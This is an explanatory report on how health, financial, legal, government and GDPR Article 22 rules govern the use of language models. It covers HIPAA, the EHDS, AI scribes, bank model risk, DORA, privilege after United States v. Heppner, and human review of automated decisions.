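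HHS had aimed to finalize its amendments to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026). The firm still expects a final rule in some form. The federal regulatory agenda now projects July 2027 (Bourque, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, 2026), though that date is a planning estimate. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that HHS has not explained the delay and might narrow the proposal.

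The existing rule divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable". An organisation can skip an addressable measure, such as encryption, if it documents why the measure is unreasonable in its case and adopts a suitable alternative where one exists. The proposal would make nearly all measures required and add a compliance audit every 12 months, according to Healthcare Law Insights (2025). It would also require multi-factor authentication, an inventory of technology and a map of how patient data move through the network.

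HHS's proposed update to the HIPAA security rules would cover AI through general duties to keep an inventory and analyse risks, with no separate AI standard. *HHS cyber plan for updating HIPAA security rules includes first-time AI requirements* (Weber, 2025) highlighted new duties to assess AI risks, but the Federal Register text is more modest than that headline suggests. It discusses AI in a request for information, alongside quantum computing and virtual reality. HHS expects the inventory to include AI software that handles patient data, and the risk analysis to consider how much data an AI tool can reach, who receives the data and who sees the output. HHS also considers that HIPAA already protects patient data in the training sets and models that a covered organisation maintains for its healthcare work.

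Some of the proposed standards would be hard to apply as written. The EHR Association, the trade body for suppliers of health records software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that HHS would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

### Records that patients give to chatbots

HIPAA does not apply when a patient pastes her blood results into ChatGPT and asks what they mean, because OpenAI is not working for her doctor. It does apply if her hospital offers a chatbot built on the same model, though she may not notice any difference between the two.

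More records are likely to leave HIPAA's protection this way. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets American users connect their medical records, and promised not to train its main models on those conversations. The new Privacy Rule will make such connections easier. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that providers will have 15 days to answer a patient's request for her records, half the previous limit, and that transfers to personal health apps will be free. The rule defines these apps as ones not managed by covered entities or business associates. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the rule's effective date as 19 January 2027. Providers must comply 180 days later.

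Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that Stannard is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing and the coordination of care. She may be right, and a patient with a rare disease could learn a lot from a model given her whole history. But the patient's protection then depends mainly on the company's own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their promises, and some health apps must notify users of breaches. A few states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent for many uses of consumer health data. In Europe, the company would be a controller under the GDPR and would need an Article 9 exception.

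### National health law in Europe

European hospitals usually rely on the medical care exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. The processing must be based on EU or national law, or on a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must handle the data or be responsible for its handling. Article 9(4) also lets each member state add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data. A hospital group may therefore find that a system it uses legally in one country is illegal in another.

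Germany and France both use this freedom to regulate hosting. In Germany, section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code governs cloud services in the statutory health system. The data may stay in Germany, elsewhere in the European Economic Area, or in a country with an EU adequacy decision if the company that processes them has an establishment in Germany. The cloud service also needs an audit report against C5, a German government security standard. A German clinic that buys a transcription tool from a start-up therefore has to ask for the C5 report even if their contract complies with the GDPR. France requires companies that host patient records for care providers to hold a certificate, whose current version requires storage in the European Economic Area.

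### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, creates a common way to access health records for *secondary use*, meaning purposes other than the patient's own care. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, and for some data, including genomic data, from 26 March 2031.

The permitted purposes include health research, which covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, expressly including AI systems. A developer that wants to train a model on hospital records will apply to a national *health data access body* and explain why it needs the data and whether anonymous data would be enough. Companies can apply as well as universities. If the body grants a permit, the hospitals have to supply the records. The developer still needs its own lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

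The regulation bans using the data to set someone's insurance premium, decide on a job offer or target advertising. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although member states may override the opt-out for certain public purposes.

The developer works with the records in a *secure processing environment*, a restricted computer system from which it may download only non-personal data. The disputed question of whether models contain personal data therefore affects whether a developer can download the model it has trained. If the model has memorised parts of the records, its weights are not anonymous and cannot be downloaded. Unless the developer limits memorisation from the start and can prove that it did, it could spend months training a model that it cannot take out of the environment.

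None of this affects a hospital that uses a model to treat its own patients. The GDPR and national health law still govern that use.

### Transcription tools in practice

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2025) covers patient safety as well as data protection. Before using a scribe, an NHS organisation needs an impact assessment and a clinical safety assessment, and it has to tell patients about the tool. Clinicians must check the notes it drafts. A tool that only transcribes speech is unlikely to count as a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably does. If it does, the supplier has to register it with the medicines regulator.

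The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's members in Northern California, has published some of the largest-scale data on AI scribes. As a healthcare provider, it needs a business associate agreement with the supplier of its scribe. It began offering the scribe to 10,000 doctors and staff in October 2023. A doctor asks the patient's permission and switches on a phone app, which in the first version transcribed the conversation without keeping the audio. The software drafts a note, and the doctor corrects it before it enters the record.

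HIPAA does not require a doctor to ask for consent before recording a consultation, because the note is part of the treatment, but California law prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it recorded consultations without consent and that the notes falsely stated that patients had agreed.

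Deleting the audio protects patients from leaks, but it removes the best evidence of what someone said. If a patient insists that she mentioned chest pain and the note omits it, nobody can check the recording. Morgan Lewis warn that deletion can also raise questions about the duty to preserve evidence in litigation.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Permanente group's first year with the scribe. More than 7,000 doctors used it in over 2.5 million consultations and saved an estimated 15,700 hours of documentation compared with non-users. That is about 22 seconds per consultation, or a little over two hours per doctor in more than a year. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so users may have differed from non-users. In the group's survey, 84% of doctors said the scribe improved their communication with patients, which the time figures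 would not measure.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 238 doctors at UCLA Health to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's or neither for two months. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about a third of their consultations. Nabla's reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while Microsoft's made no statistically significant difference. Both tools date from 2024, so current models may do better. Doctors occasionally found clinically significant errors in the drafts, and checking for these takes up some of the time a scribe saves.

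## What do the rules for banks, lawyers and public bodies add?

Banks, law firms and public bodies have duties beyond data protection law. Most of these duties restrict the choice of supplier and the terms of the contract, and few forbid the use of language models. In American litigation, it can also matter who entered the prompt.

### Customer privacy at American banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal privacy law for American finance. It protects non-public personal information that banks, insurers and other financial companies hold about consumers, meaning people who buy financial products for personal, family or household purposes. It covers information about a baker's home mortgage but not about the loan to her bakery.

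A bank must normally let customers opt out before it shares their information with an unaffiliated company. The Act makes an exception for service providers, so the bank can have a supplier's model summarise the baker's mortgage file even if she has opted out. The bank must have described such sharing in its privacy notice, and the contract must stop the supplier from using the file for anything else. If the supplier wanted to train a general model on the file, the exception would no longer apply and the baker could opt out. The GDPR is stricter, because a European bank would need a lawful basis for sharing the file even if she never objected.

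Under the Act's security standards, banks must also choose suppliers that can protect the data, bind them by contract and check on them afterwards.

### Testing the model

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks first managed it for statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants. An independent team can test a scoring model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. A language model that summarises complaints is harder to test because two different summaries can both be good, and because the supplier may replace the model after the bank has tested it.

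In the United States, guidance from 2011 set the standard for managing the risks of banks' models until the federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of these agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not the language model that drafts its letters. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

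The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to language models. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to work out many of the details themselves, especially for AI agents.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. Examiners are to give more weight to what would happen if a system failed, and to how much it can do without a person, than to how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) highlights that banks may need to govern the new data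 a model creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, and to review privacy again whenever the model, supplier, data or purpose changes.

The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but banks will still have to answer examiners' questions. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that federal examiners now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for AI. Banks can prepare for these questions, but no rule defines which answers are good enough.

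In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued statement SS1/23 in 2023. It applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, and it defines a model broadly enough to include one whose output is text. These banks have to list their models, rank them by risk, monitor them in use and have independent staff validate them. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank's deputy governor explains that the statement's principles do not depend on the technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI (Breeden, 2026).

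British firms broadly support this approach but want more practical advice, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published in July. A sensible way to validate a model that summarises complaints might be to test it on 500 old ones. Staff would mark every error in the summaries and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### The contract terms that suppliers resist

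The EU's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and is meant to keep them running when their technology fails. A firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and every contract must state where the supplier processes data and how the firm gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt. DORA requires stricter contract terms when the service supports a "critical or important" function, which would probably include handling an insurer's injury claims but not polishing press releases.

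Some of the stricter terms fit badly with the standard contracts of AI suppliers:

- **Audits.** The firm and its supervisor need unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. OpenAI's standard limit of one audit a year falls short of that. A supplier that serves thousands of customers from the same machines also has a fair objection, because one bank's inspectors might see another bank's data. DORA lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance in that case.
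- **Subcontractors.** The firm has to understand the chain of companies behind a critical service and be able to object to changes. For the supplier, a single bank's objection could hold up a change that affects all its customers.
- **Leaving.** The supplier has to keep the service going for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. AI companies regularly retire old models, often on a few months' notice, and a replacement may handle the bank's prompts differently.
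- **Attack tests.** The supplier has to take part when supervisors require the bank to undergo a simulated attack on its live systems.

A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one will often find it easier to buy the model through a big cloud company that already offers a DORA addendum. EU supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies on it, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

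### The UK's dependence on a few suppliers

If dozens of banks use the same model and it fails, they all lose it at once. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* argues that UK banks have "no viable option" except a small number of global AI and cloud companies. It calls on the government to speed up its regime for critical third parties, under which the Treasury can place a supplier under the direct oversight of financial regulators. According to Breeden, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by April 2026, although the parliamentary committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of the year.

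The plan also proposes a voluntary assurance scheme. Each bank now sends the supplier its own questionnaire and validates the same model separately. Under the scheme, an independent assessor would check a supplier once against agreed standards on matters such as security, reliability and data protection. Regulators might then accept the assessor's certificate as evidence of basic checks, but each bank would remain responsible for how it uses the model.

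This would save a lot of duplicate work, particularly for small banks. A bank would still not know whether the model summarises its own complaints correctly, since the assessor would not have tested the model on them. It could also make the concentration worse if many banks choose the first few certified suppliers. The plan's separate proposal for a shared, anonymous record of AI incidents and near misses might help, because banks that use the same model would learn of a fault at one of them.

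### What lawyers must keep confidential

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is a professional rule that covers all information about a client's case, whoever supplied it. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose certain communications to a court or an opponent. In the United States, it generally covers only confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A client's old bank statements are confidential in the lawyer's hands, but giving the lawyer a copy does not make them privileged.

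The American Bar Association applied the confidentiality duty to language models in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Before entering client information, lawyers must assess who might gain access to it, by reading the supplier's terms or asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, the client must give informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client needs to know the particular risks. The opinion also warns about leaks within a firm. An assistant that searches every case file could show one client's secrets to lawyers who act for a competitor. The opinion is advisory, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers.

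In Germany, a lawyer who reveals a client's secret can face criminal charges. Lawyers may share secrets with a technology company whose services they need, as long as a contract binds the company to secrecy. If the company works from abroad, the secrets generally need protection comparable to that in Germany.

### Chatbots and privilege

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* on whether a defendant's exchanges with a public AI service were privileged (Rakoff, 2026). He found no earlier decision on the point. According to the ruling, Bradley Heppner, a company executive, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He included information from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude, and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found 31 of these documents when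 they searched his home.

Rakoff decided that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to decide. Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so the question was whether he intended to obtain legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims providing it. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. He had also given up any privilege in the lawyers' information by sharing it with Claude.

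Only the finding on confidentiality depended on the kind of account. A business contract that bans training and limits disclosure would have given Heppner a better argument on that point, but Claude would still not have been his lawyer. So even if a company has an enterprise account, an opponent may be able to demand the chatbot's answer to a manager who asked whether a planned dismissal was legal. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about some enterprise services and advises companies to put their lawyers in charge of such tools. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

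Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers had neither written nor requested the reports, and the reports did not reflect their strategy. A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan had protected the ChatGPT material of someone who had no lawyer. The two rulings, which WLF (2026) contrasts, are partly compatible because people who represent themselves have to prepare their own cases, whereas Heppner had lawyers who could have directed the work.

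Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. They also fear that it will deter people from using tools that make legal help affordable. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result. The critics are right that a company's access to data cannot alone determine whether privilege applies, since email providers also store messages between clients and lawyers. But Heppner, unlike those clients, was not writing to a lawyer.

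The ruling did not decide how courts should treat a lawyer's own use of a model, or the use of a tool that is not public. A law firm has a stronger claim to privilege if its lawyers direct the work and it uses a business account where the provider does not train models on its data. According to Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*, bar associations had already warned lawyers about public tools in ethics opinions.

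### Documents from the other side

Courts can also restrict what litigants do with an opponent's confidential documents. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports that one court banned the use of "open-loop" AI tools, which may expose what users enter, on any documents the parties exchanged. The court required closed tools instead.

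A ruling of 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman* extends this to agents. The court's protective order required written confirmation of safeguards on deletion, access and security before anyone submitted confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder of Airbnb's files without providing that confirmation. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Tillman denied uploading the files, arguing that they had stayed on his own drive. The judge decided that giving the agent access counted as submitting them. Tillman admitted that the agent had reviewed an expert report, and an agent that relies on a model in the cloud has to send that model the text it reads. Law firms that use agents should check which folders the agents can open before saving protected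 documents there.

### Which models officials may use

In government, the sensitivity of the data largely determines which models officials may use. American federal agencies rate their unclassified systems low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a leak, an improper change or an outage could cause. The most sensitive data in a system sets the rating, so connecting an assistant for routine letters to a database of informants can raise its rating to high. Classified information needs separately approved networks.

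For unclassified data in the cloud, agencies use FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own work. Approval covers a particular service, not the model it uses. In 2024, for example, Microsoft obtained approval at the high level to offer OpenAI's models in its government cloud. That approval would not have covered an official who pasted an agency file into a personal ChatGPT account, even if the account used the same model.

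France's counterpart, SecNumCloud, also requires the provider to have its head office in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% individually and 39% together. A 2024 law requires French state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by foreign authorities. Private customers also worry about such access under the US CLOUD Act. Services that use American technology can still qualify for SecNumCloud if they are under European control. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that runs Google's cloud software, qualified in December 2025. Officials can run an open-weight model on any qualified service, but not a model that its developer offers only through American-controlled clouds.

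### Police and tax files

When European police investigate crimes, national laws based on the *Law Enforcement Directive* (2016) apply instead of the GDPR. Police may use special category data only where strictly necessary, and their systems must log who consulted or disclosed a record. As far as possible, police must also distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. A language model can easily miss these distinctions. If an officer writes that a neighbour "seemed nervous and may know more", a summary that lists the neighbour as a suspect could lead to a search of the wrong house.

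In the United States, the FBI's security policy requires fingerprint checks for people with unescorted access to unencrypted criminal justice information. The requirement could cover a supplier's staff who review flagged prompts, so a police force needs a service without such review, or one with cleared reviewers.

Section 6103 of the US tax code bars officials from disclosing return information, including whether someone's return is being examined, unless the code allows it. Deliberate breaches carry a penalty of up to five years in prison. State agencies that receive federal tax data may not process it on computers outside the United States or give contractors abroad access to it. A supplier that sends prompts to whichever region has spare capacity is therefore unsuitable for these agencies, even if its security is good.

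### The rules by sector

| Sector | Data protected | Duty added to general privacy law | Practical effect on a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks and insurers | Consumers' non-public financial information | Limits on sharing and reuse; supervision of suppliers | The contract bans the supplier from training on customer files |
| Larger UK banks | Any data a model uses | Independent validation and monitoring under SS1/23 | Staff test the model before use and after each change of version |
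| EU financial firms | Any data a technology supplier handles | DORA's terms on audits, subcontractors and exit | A supplier's standard contract may not be enough for critical work |
| US lawyers | All information about a client's case | Confidentiality, and informed consent for tools that learn from inputs | A business account without training; lawyers direct any use for legal advice |
| US federal agencies | Unclassified government data, by level of harm | Agency authorisation, usually based on FedRAMP | Officials can use a model only through an approved service |
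| French state bodies | Particularly sensitive state data | Protection from access by foreign authorities | A host under European control, often with an open-weight model |
| EU police | Data used to investigate crime | Strict necessity, access logs and separate categories of people | Officers check that summaries keep suspects and witnesses apart |
| US agencies with federal tax data | Tax returns and related information | Statutory secrecy with criminal penalties | The model and everyone with access stay in the United States |

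## When may a language model make a decision about a person?

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR lets a language model refuse someone a loan, a job or a welfare benefit by itself only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The rule does not apply when a human makes the decision with the model's help, but that human has to do more than approve the model's output. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser rule in February 2026.

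### What Article 22 prohibits

Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 applies only if a case meets three conditions.

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- **It is based solely on automated processing.** *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the subject, equates this with the absence of meaningful human intervention. An official who signs whatever the model proposes does not take the decision outside the article.
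- **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** Ending a benefit changes someone's legal rights. The GDPR's own examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Sorting customers' emails by topic would rarely qualify.

The same decision can affect people differently. Inside Privacy reports that the UK regulator's draft guidance gives the example of a frozen bank account, which might inconvenience one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. The draft encourages organisations to protect everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

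The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

| Exception | Where it might apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An instant answer on a small online loan | Being cheaper does not make full automation necessary |
| EU or national law authorises it | Routine tax assessments | The law itself must contain safeguards |
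| The person explicitly consents | An applicant who chooses an automated test over an interview | The choice must be free |

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

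### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but said the individual factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

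The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a low score. If SCHUFA had made no decision, as it argued, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

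Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. A company that builds its own profiles of job applicants and sells the scores to employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. A supplier that only runs a model on one employer's instructions is usually a processor, so the employer remains responsible for the decision.

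### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation a person is owed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

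The Court decided that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights, as the law blog Data Protection Report explains.

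Explaining a decision is difficult with a language model. If an employer asks the model why it ranked an applicant 212th, it will generate a plausible new explanation, which may not describe what produced the ranking. A better method is to change one fact in the application and run the ranking again. Because a model's answers can vary, the employer would have to run each version several times. The employer might then be able to tell the applicant that she fell below the cut-off in 19 of 20 runs, and that with two more years of experience she would have been above it in most runs.

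### Ranking applicants and drafting benefit decisions

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, a model ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 30. The recruiter decides about those 30 people, but the ranking is the decision for the other 370, even if the recruiter clicks "reject" for each of them.

The employer would struggle to find an exception. EU guidelines adopted in 2017 accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but a recruiter can read 400 applications without it. Consent is as doubtful here as elsewhere in employment. CVs also often mention a disability, a church or a trade union, which triggers the stricter condition for special category data.

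For a welfare agency, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the model does. If an official decides the claim and the model only writes the letter, the article does not apply, as with the insurer whose claims handler sets the amount of a settlement. If the model proposes an outcome and the official signs it, whether the article applies depends on the quality of the official's review. If the model decides alone, the agency needs a law that authorises this and contains safeguards. Errors can harm many claimants. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) recalls that a system Michigan introduced in 2013 falsely accused more than 20,000 unemployment claimants of fraud, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

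### What makes human review real

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its March 2026 findings on recruitment, a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO examined believed that their software only supported decisions, but it found that they were often making solely automated ones. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejections are therefore automated decisions, even though the greens were properly reviewed. People who helped to design the software do not count as reviewers, because they never saw the individual candidates.

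The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, turns the idea into working conditions. It suggests that:

- the job description states that reviewers may override the system
- reviewers have a maximum number of cases per shift and can halt the whole system without reprisal
- two people independently check decisions with legal effects
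- managers track how often reviewers override the system, and regularly plant errors to see whether they notice

Planted errors are especially useful because an override rate alone is ambiguous. A reviewer who never overrides the model may be working with an excellent model or may have stopped reading. If she also misses eight of ten planted errors, the employer can tell that she has stopped reading.

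*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career. An agency that ranks its staff by cases closed per hour penalises reviewers who take the time to disagree. The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent correction, the institution should not put it into use.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

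Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and estimates of it vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, these shares fell to about 20% and 46%.

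Other experiments found much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Some of the 560 assessments involved correct advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them more serious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

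*BiasLab* (2026) cites a recruitment study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

Showing reviewers the model's reasons may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, which is a problem when a model summarises a 300-page benefit file.

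Staff often ignore machine output outside the laboratory too. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An employer therefore has to measure its own reviewers' error rate on its own cases rather than rely on a rate from somebody else's experiment.

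### What review costs in labour

Suppose an agency handles 1,000 benefit claims a month and an official needs 30 minutes to decide each one without a model, for a total of 500 hours. With a model, the official reviews every draft decision and redoes 10% of the claims from the beginning. Redoing those 100 claims takes 50 hours.

| Review per claim | Hours reviewing | Hours redoing claims | Hours saved | Share of labour saved |
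|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 | 50 | 433 | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 50 | 367 | 73% |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 50 | 283 | 57% |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 50 | 117 | 23% |
| 27 minutes | 450 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Two independent reviewers who each spend 10 minutes use as much staff time as one who spends 20. The agency could instead check a 10% sample, but the other 90% of decisions would be automated and would need an exception under Article 22.

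Measured time savings have sometimes been small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those using a language model took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, but the 8% difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, while the doctors who used it scored only two points higher. This result is awkward for Article 22 because it suggests that a human decision-maker can make the outcome worse. However, written cases leave out much of what a doctor or benefits official has to find out.

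Magesh and colleagues tested a model on that part of the work in a randomised trial using past unemployment claims in Colorado. The model suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for claimants and employers. Staff rated it highly, but their work was no better or faster than that of colleagues without it, though it may have been more consistent. The claims data had to stay in the agency's own computing environment, so the team fine-tuned open-weight models instead of using the strongest models available.

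### The UK's looser rule

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*). Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. The change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

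A British employer may now rely on legitimate interest to let a model reject job applicants. It has to tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. The law firm Littler notes that tighter restrictions remain for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, so these could apply when a CV mentions an illness.

This could save a lot of labour. Officials at the agency in the example would spend 25 hours a month on 50 full reviews if British law applied, no claim involved health data and 5% of claimants asked for a review. In the EU, the agency could work this way only if one of the three exceptions applied.

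The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), has been in draft since 31 March and will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making such decisions in 2024. It explains that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because a person is involved. The ICO's recruitment inquiry found that this involvement was often nominal, so the true figures are probably higher.

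### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets further duties for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as recruitment, the evaluation of workers, credit scoring and decisions on essential public benefits. Software that performs only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, unless it profiles people. A model that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that only corrects the grammar of rejection letters probably isn't. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk.

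These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Parliament and the Council agreed the change in May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the change, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

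The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts or toys (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

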